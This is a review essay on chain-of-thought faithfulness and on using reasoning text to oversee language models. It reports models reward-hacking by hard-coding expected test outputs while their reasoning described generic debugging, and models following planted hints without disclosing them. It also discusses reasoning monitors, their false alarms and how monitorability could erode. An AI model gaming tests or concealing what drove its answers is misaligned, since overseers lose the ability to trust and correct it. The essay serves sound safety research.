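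Researchers disagree about how much a model that reads finished reasoning relies on the stated answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) hypothesizes that the model mostly follows explicit answer text and relies less on the steps before it. But in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), deleting every sentence that stated the answer barely reduced the benefit of the text. On LogiQA, the loss was about half a percentage point.

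*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead blocks the question inside the network. In a transformer, each position collects information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. CASE prevents the answer's positions from attending to the question. It also fine-tunes the model to give the answer that the reasoning supports, using examples in which the reasoning leads to a different answer, the question contains a misleading cue, or the question is missing.

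They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Their method's combined score on four faithfulness tests was on average 37% higher than the best competing method's, with almost the same accuracy (74.88% against 74.80%).

Most of the improvement came from blocking attention to the question. On easy science questions, replacing Llama's reasoning with dots changed 4.2% of its answers originally, 7.8% after the fine-tuning alone, and 61.0% with the blocking alone. The design nearly guarantees a large change, because a model that can't attend to the question has little information to answer from when its reasoning is a row of dots.

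Information about the question can also get past the block, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the network's internal state at each word of the reasoning can carry information that the word does not express. Selection-Inference and the method from Viteri and colleagues avoid this because the model reads the reasoning afresh as plain text. On true-or-false questions, CASE also has to leave the statement visible. For these, changing the question but not the reasoning changed 48% of Llama's answers, up from 38% before CASE.

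### Measuring the flow and training on it

Jia and colleagues, whose three conditions for faithfulness were sufficiency, completeness and necessity, turned those conditions into measurements. For sufficiency, they check how confidently a separate model can predict the answer from the text. For the other two, they calculate how strongly a tiny change to each token's internal representation would affect the answer. If gₜ is that sensitivity for token t, the share that belongs to the prompt is

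Σ gₜ over the prompt / Σ gₜ over all tokens,

and the share that belongs to the reasoning has the same form. A low share for the prompt suggests completeness, and a high share for the reasoning suggests necessity.

To validate these measures, they compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. All three measures rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful. An alternative measure of necessity, which compares the answer probabilities with and without access to the reasoning, ranked the models in the opposite order. With only two models, however, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have had an even chance of ranking them correctly.

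They then changed how models learn from rewards for correct answers. In their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, the model answers as usual during training, but only the positions in the reasoning text contribute directly to its parameter updates. This is meant to make the model better at reasoning in its text rather than at answering without it.

In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model did arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed the hint without mentioning it. To test whether the hint affected the answer directly or through the written reasoning, the researchers changed its value in either the prompt or the reasoning and measured which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the prompt's effect increasingly outweighed the reasoning's. With CoT Gradient, the reasoning had at least about as much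 effect as the prompt, so the hint's direct effect was weaker but had not necessarily disappeared.

In another experiment, models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs. The 4-billion-parameter model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, whichever training method the researchers used. The reasoning text nearly always revealed the cheating after training with CoT Gradient, but almost never did after ordinary training, when it described generic debugging instead.

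The effect carried over to a situation the training had not included. Qwen2.5-7B trained on math problems without hints and was then tested on problems with wrong hints. After CoT Gradient, it followed the hints about as often as after ordinary training, but its text reflected the hint in about 90% of those cases by the looser of two measures. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly makes shortcuts visible and doesn't always remove them.

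### When the task does the forcing

On some problems, a model can't do without its text however it was built. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves this for "maximally serial" tasks, which formalise the idea of a long series of dependent steps. Let succ(π) be a model's accuracy and succ(π^Φ) its accuracy after a procedure Φ replaces its chain of thought. The difference,

Δ = succ(π) − succ(π^Φ),

shows how much the model needed what it had written. If the replacement doesn't depend on the content of the original text, accuracy on these tasks falls to what a transformer could achieve without reasoning. No training method can prevent this, because the limit comes from what the network can compute when it answers.

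*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments, where the text influenced the answer more as tasks got harder for the model. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output was less likely to let an error in its text affect the answer, because it had learned to check its work. A model can do easy tasks without its text, so a developer who wants the answer to depend on the text in those tasks still has to force it to.

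## Could reasoning text be trusted as a way to oversee a model?

Some researchers cared about faithfulness because they hoped to use written reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour. People usually judge a model by its outputs, but a model with bad aims could behave well until it had a chance to pursue them. If the model has to plan in writing, and the text accurately records the plan, a person or a program can read it and step in before the model acts. Unfaithful reasoning on a math problem does little harm to someone who can check the answer, but it would prevent this kind of oversight from working.

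### Lanham's proposal

In August 2022 Tamera Lanham, later the first author of the study that cut models' reasoning short, turned this hope into a research plan called externalized reasoning oversight. A developer would have a language model write out its reasoning and supervise the model by reading it. Chain-of-thought prompts, scratchpads and Selection-Inference all counted as ways to do this. These methods were already raising scores on logic and math tests, so a safety method could build on techniques developers wanted anyway.

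The plan had three parts:

- Test whether a model's reasoning is authentic. Lanham admitted that the word was vague. She wanted it to cover whatever a reader needs in order to trust that reasoning people disapprove of could not go unnoticed.
- Build models that pass the tests. A network with fewer layers can do fewer steps internally, so it might depend more on its text. Developers could also train a second network to guess the answer from the model's internal state partway through the reasoning, and train the model to make those guesses fail.
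- Oversee the reasoning. A program could read the text as the model runs and block actions that rest on deceptive or power-seeking reasoning. Developers could also train the model on people's approval of its reasoning, though Lanham warned that this might teach it to obscure its reasoning.

Lanham pointed out that experimenters can edit the reasoning text as well as read it, so they can check whether it causes the answer. Her first tests gave only qualitative evidence, and she had barely begun to work out what it means for a model to be "actually using" a step. She kept the list of tests in a separate document behind a simple puzzle to keep web crawlers from adding it to a future model's training data.

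Lanham also listed ways the plan could fail. Authentic reasoning might be impossible to test for, build, or oversee. The resulting models also had to be about as capable as ordinary ones to be a real alternative. She later became more worried that developers would find ways to give models extra computation without producing readable text.

### Objections and replies

One commenter argued that even completely honest reasoning might not help. Humans have driven many species to extinction without trying to, for example by clearing forests. An AI might cause a disaster as a side effect of a large project, and never write about harming people because it never considered them. The overseer would have to foresee the harm without help from the text. Asking the model whether its plan will kill anyone covers only one kind of harm, and asking it which other questions to ask assumes people can already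 trust its judgment.

Lanham replied that she was targeting only models that reason their way to deception or to seeking power, and that other dangers would remain even if the plan succeeded. That seems right, but it is a large concession, because even when faithful text can reveal what a model considered, a reader still has to work out what it overlooked.

Another commenter said that people often deceive themselves in their inner speech, giving acceptable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, and asked why a language model wouldn't do the same. Lanham answered that good tests should detect reasoning that does not cause the conclusion. She thought that even without such tests, a design like Selection-Inference would leave less room for long stretches of motivated reasoning, although that system can still select facts that favour a particular answer.

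A third worry was that the first part of the plan, fully verifying that text matches a network's internal process, would require solving much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. Later researchers avoided some of this difficulty by testing for particular failures, such as answers that do not depend on the text. Passing such a test establishes much less than the authenticity Lanham wanted.

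Some commenters also objected that many decisions are easier to make than to explain, so a model that has to explain everything may lose out to one that does not. One reply accepted this but hoped that explainable work, such as math and programming, would be enough to make AI systems transformative. Developers later adopted long written reasoning because it made models more capable, so Lanham's position has fared better on this point than the objectors expected.

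Researchers still worry that if training rewards correct conclusions, a model may gradually use words in ways that people cannot follow, because ordinary language may not be the most efficient way to store the information it needs. Korbak and colleagues listed the same risk in 2025.

### Supervising the steps

Lanham's plan resembled one at Ought, a research organisation that was building tools for reasoning with language models. Ought's *The spectrum* (April 2022) distinguishes two ways to build a machine learning system. An outcome-based system learns from its final results, with all its parts adjusted together. In a process-based system, people break the task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly.

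People already trust some things because of the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although nobody had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted AI to help with questions such as a policy's effects over several decades, where waiting for the outcome is impractical. It also feared that a capable system trained on outcomes would learn to make the measurements look good by whatever means were easiest.

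A process-based system asked whether iron supplements would help someone might search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. Developers could train a separate component for each step.

The post also warns against assuming that a component does what its label says. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Go and chess, has a part that looks like a model of the game. But training adjusted all of the system's parts together to win games, so this part need not represent the game in a way people can interpret. The same caution applies to a passage labelled "reasoning" in a model that learned only from final answers.

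Ought conceded that training everything together almost always gives a better score on any single measure. Uesato and colleagues' results that November were more encouraging. Training on human-written steps produced about as many right answers as training on outcomes, with fewer errors in the steps. In OpenAI's *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a reward model trained on steps was also more reliable than one trained on outcomes, though OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside math.

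Even so, developers now train reasoning models mostly on outcomes. A commenter on the online announcement of Korbak and colleagues' paper recalled that safety researchers once broadly agreed that supervising the reasoning process should come first.

Korbak and colleagues are undecided about rewarding a model for valid or inoffensive reasoning steps. This might make the model reason more safely, but it might also make the text a less faithful record of how the model decides. Ought's design is less exposed to this problem because later components have to work from what earlier ones produce. In a single network, a reward for good-looking steps can improve the steps without changing what caused the answer.

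### A tool, a witness or something to measure

The most hopeful position treats the text as part of the computation. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests thinking of the text more as a tool, like a scratchpad, than as a story about the reasoning. Someone who needs paper to multiply two long numbers does not write down every thought, but the important intermediate results are on the page. This argument requires only that the model needs the text and uses its words in roughly the ordinary way, even if the model is not honest or cannot describe itself.

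Korbak and colleagues add that reasoning text has already proved useful. Models that exploited flaws in their training rewards, or obeyed malicious instructions on a web page, often wrote that they were doing so, with phrases like "Let's hack". In some tests, monitors that read the reasoning caught more misbehaviour than monitors that saw only the actions.

Sceptics compare reasoning text to testimony from a witness nobody has reason to believe. We normally accept testimony because we think the speaker knows what happened and has some reason to report it accurately. A language model's training encourages convincing text but doesn't check it against the model's computation. Ye and Durrett warned in 2022 that such text could lead users to accept wrong answers.

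This also matters outside safety research. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, found that 16 of the 42 medical AI papers and 17 of the 27 autonomous systems papers it examined treated chain of thought as a way to interpret models. The sceptics need only show that a reader of one convincing transcript can't tell whether to rely on it, even if such text is usually accurate.

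A more empirical group wants to measure faithfulness before anyone relies on it. In 2023, Anthropic's *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* stressed that how much models rely on their written reasoning varies with the task and the size of the model. The optimists and the sceptics may therefore each be right about different cases, and a general argument can't settle who is right about a particular user's case. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers test how well people can monitor each new model through its text, publish the results and consider them before releasing it.

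This seems the most reasonable position, but it depends heavily on good measurements. One test may miss a fault that another detects, so *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses several metrics, including one for whether the reasoning still works when paraphrased. Korbak and colleagues point out that most evaluations use simple questions and answers, whereas the worst risks probably involve models carrying out long tasks.

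### Planting an influence on the answer

None of the 2022 experiments deliberately influenced a model's answer and then checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the influence. Zelikman and colleagues came closest in *STaR* by giving a model the right answers as hints, but they did this to produce training examples that read as if the model had worked without hints.

An overseer needs such a test because reasoning text can be factually correct and logically sound yet omit the factor that decided the answer.

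In the first well-known test of this kind, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard tasks. In some prompts, the position of the right answer followed a pattern, and in others an authority figure favoured an answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these features systematically changed the models' answers, but that the explanations never mentioned them.

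Most tests of causal dependence change the reasoning text, but Turpin and colleagues changed the question. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how others have used their result, describes the result as evidence against a naive picture in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning text. The result doesn't show how much of the question's influence goes through the text, which may still matter a great deal.

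In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Texts that did not mention the hint tended to be longer than those that did.

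In March 2026, Young applied a similar design to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints towards a randomly chosen wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to that option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read the reasoning and judged whether it openly depended on the hint. Across all cases, 69.7% of the texts did, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

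The table shows the results for the five hints given in words. The last column comes from a more lenient method, which accepted any text that matched certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Answers changed | Disclosed, by the strict judge (%) | Disclosed, by the lenient method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
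| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The results for the professor hint depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging it. Nearly all the texts passed the lenient method, which looks for phrases that mention, for example, a professor's opinion, but the strict judge classified only about half as presenting the hint as a reason for the answer. An overseer could usually learn from these texts that the hint was present, but would often be misled about why the model chose its answer.

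In some of the cases with no disclosure, the hint may also have had no effect. Models sometimes change their answers for unrelated reasons, and a few of those changes will match the hinted option by chance. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and 186 answers changed to match it. If 186 of the 650 changes in the first row were chance matches, and none of those texts cited the hint, the disclosure rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. This estimate is rough because moving an option to the top may itself influence a model. The same correction would make little difference to the hints that changed thousands of answers.

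DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge counted more kinds of statements as acknowledgment. A model's disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact hints and the judge's instructions.

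Both studies agree that reasoning models often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer. Zaman and Srivastava object that omitting a hint does not make the rest of the account unfaithful. But if an overseer needs to know about the hint, the text is still a poor source, even if it reports the other considerations truthfully.

### Hints that take no working out

A model can use "the professor thinks it's B" without writing anything down, so these tests cover the cases where we should expect the text to be least informative. Korbak and colleagues argue that harder tasks are different. Their argument has four steps:

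1. For a long enough series of dependent steps, a transformer has to use the text as working memory.
2. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so by default they use words in the text much as people do.
3. Many of the most dangerous things an AI could do, such as sabotaging a project without anyone noticing, would probably take long planning.
4. Some of that planning should therefore appear in the text, in a form people can read.

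Only the first step follows from the architecture. The second is a claim about how current models behave, and Korbak and colleagues call the third an open question, because some harmful actions may take little reasoning. Even if all three hold, the harmful part of the plan may be simple enough for the network to work out internally, leaving only the harmless part in the text.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. A model may write down its plan out of habit even on a task it could do without writing, and that habit is useful but less dependable. Korbak also points out in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

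METR tested the argument by making the hints harder. Its researchers used math problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those a model got wrong in all ten attempts. They then gave the model a clue to the answer. If it now answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue.

The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to small puzzles. In one, two colleagues email about a brainteaser that asks how long a piece of pasta was before Henry the donkey ate 3 inches of it, leaving 8. One colleague mentions that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer, so the clue points to 11 + 4, or 15. To test whether a model needed written reasoning to solve a clue, METR asked it for the solution without any reasoning. If the model succeeded no more than 1% of the time, METR classed the clue as requiring written reasoning. Every model tried could solve three hints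 from Anthropic's earlier tests without reasoning at least 99% of the time.

METR also used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the text to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one only requires it to contain every major step in working the clue out. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 to get 16 and then adds 7. The text fails the strict test because it attributes the calculation to an invented dream instead of acknowledging the clue, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the full calculation.

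Under the strict definition, the models were unreliable even with complex clues. Under the relaxed one, METR found at most three unfaithful texts in 21,272 runs where the clue required written reasoning, and thought it might have mislabeled those three. The same texts can therefore be an excellent record of a model's work even when they are unreliable as the model's account of itself.

METR had chosen clues that the models could solve only by writing out the steps, so we would expect the steps to appear somewhere in the text. It is more informative that another model could recognise them, because this means the words kept their ordinary meaning.

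METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge whether a model had used a clue, showing it only the problem, the reasoning and the final output. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. Even for trivial clues, it detected about 99% on average. Part of the reason may be that a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the text contains no real solution, while a biased answer to an ordinary multiple-choice question does not stand out in this way.

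If misbehaviour is rare, a detector's false alarms can far outnumber the real cases it catches. Suppose a model uses a clue in 10 of 10,000 runs. A detector with METR's error rates would catch nearly all 10, but also flag about 380 runs in which the model didn't use the clue. That could still be useful where checking the flagged runs takes little effort, and Korbak and colleagues make a similar point about monitors with many false alarms.

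Another limitation is that METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models pay attention to the clues, which they usually ignored, and this may also have made them more likely to discuss the clues. The clues were also short puzzles, far simpler than planning a deception. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes the result fairly cautiously, as evidence that automated monitoring detects complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning.

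### From prompted models to trained reasoners

The argument from working memory applies to both 2022 models and current ones, since nearly all of them are transformers. The disclosure rates and error rates are harder to apply to current models because the role of the text has changed. In 2022 the chain of thought was part of the model's reply, but a current reasoning model usually writes a long thinking section before a separate reply. In Young's study, the median thinking section ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens depending on the model, whereas the chains of thought that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 averaged four sentences.

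Korbak and colleagues argue that because developers mostly reward the final answer and not the thinking section, the thinking may contain things the model has learned to leave out of its replies, such as an intention to misbehave. If so, the sceptics' point about training text to look good applies more to the reply than to the thinking.

Young's results fit this. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of thinking sections but only 28.6% of replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they know. A simpler explanation, which may account for much of the gap, is that a reply only has to select an option and doesn't need to discuss the prompt. Either way, a user who sees only the reply learns much less than one who reads the thinking.

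Reasoning models also seem to disclose some influences more often than ordinary ones. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* compared them using cues like Young's. When the cue was information from an unethical source, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.8 points higher than DeepSeek-V3. When the cue was the Stanford professor, QwQ-32B scored 81.7% and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so training to reason may not explain the whole gap.

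Rewarding right answers does not reliably produce disclosure, however. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found this training improved disclosure only modestly before the gains levelled off. Where training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This is consistent with the argument about necessity, since a model can exploit a simple hint without writing about it and is not rewarded for mentioning it. Young's 12 models had all been trained for reasoning, yet their rates spanned 50 percentage points, and two models with 32 billion parameters each scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

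Changes in training may also make the text less informative. Korbak and colleagues worry that rewards for a pleasant reply could affect the thinking section too, since the same parameters produce both. Developers can also score the thinking by mistake, as OpenAI did in an incident discussed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Other researchers are developing networks that reason at length internally without turning that reasoning into words. The argument that hard reasoning must pass through the text would not apply to those networks.
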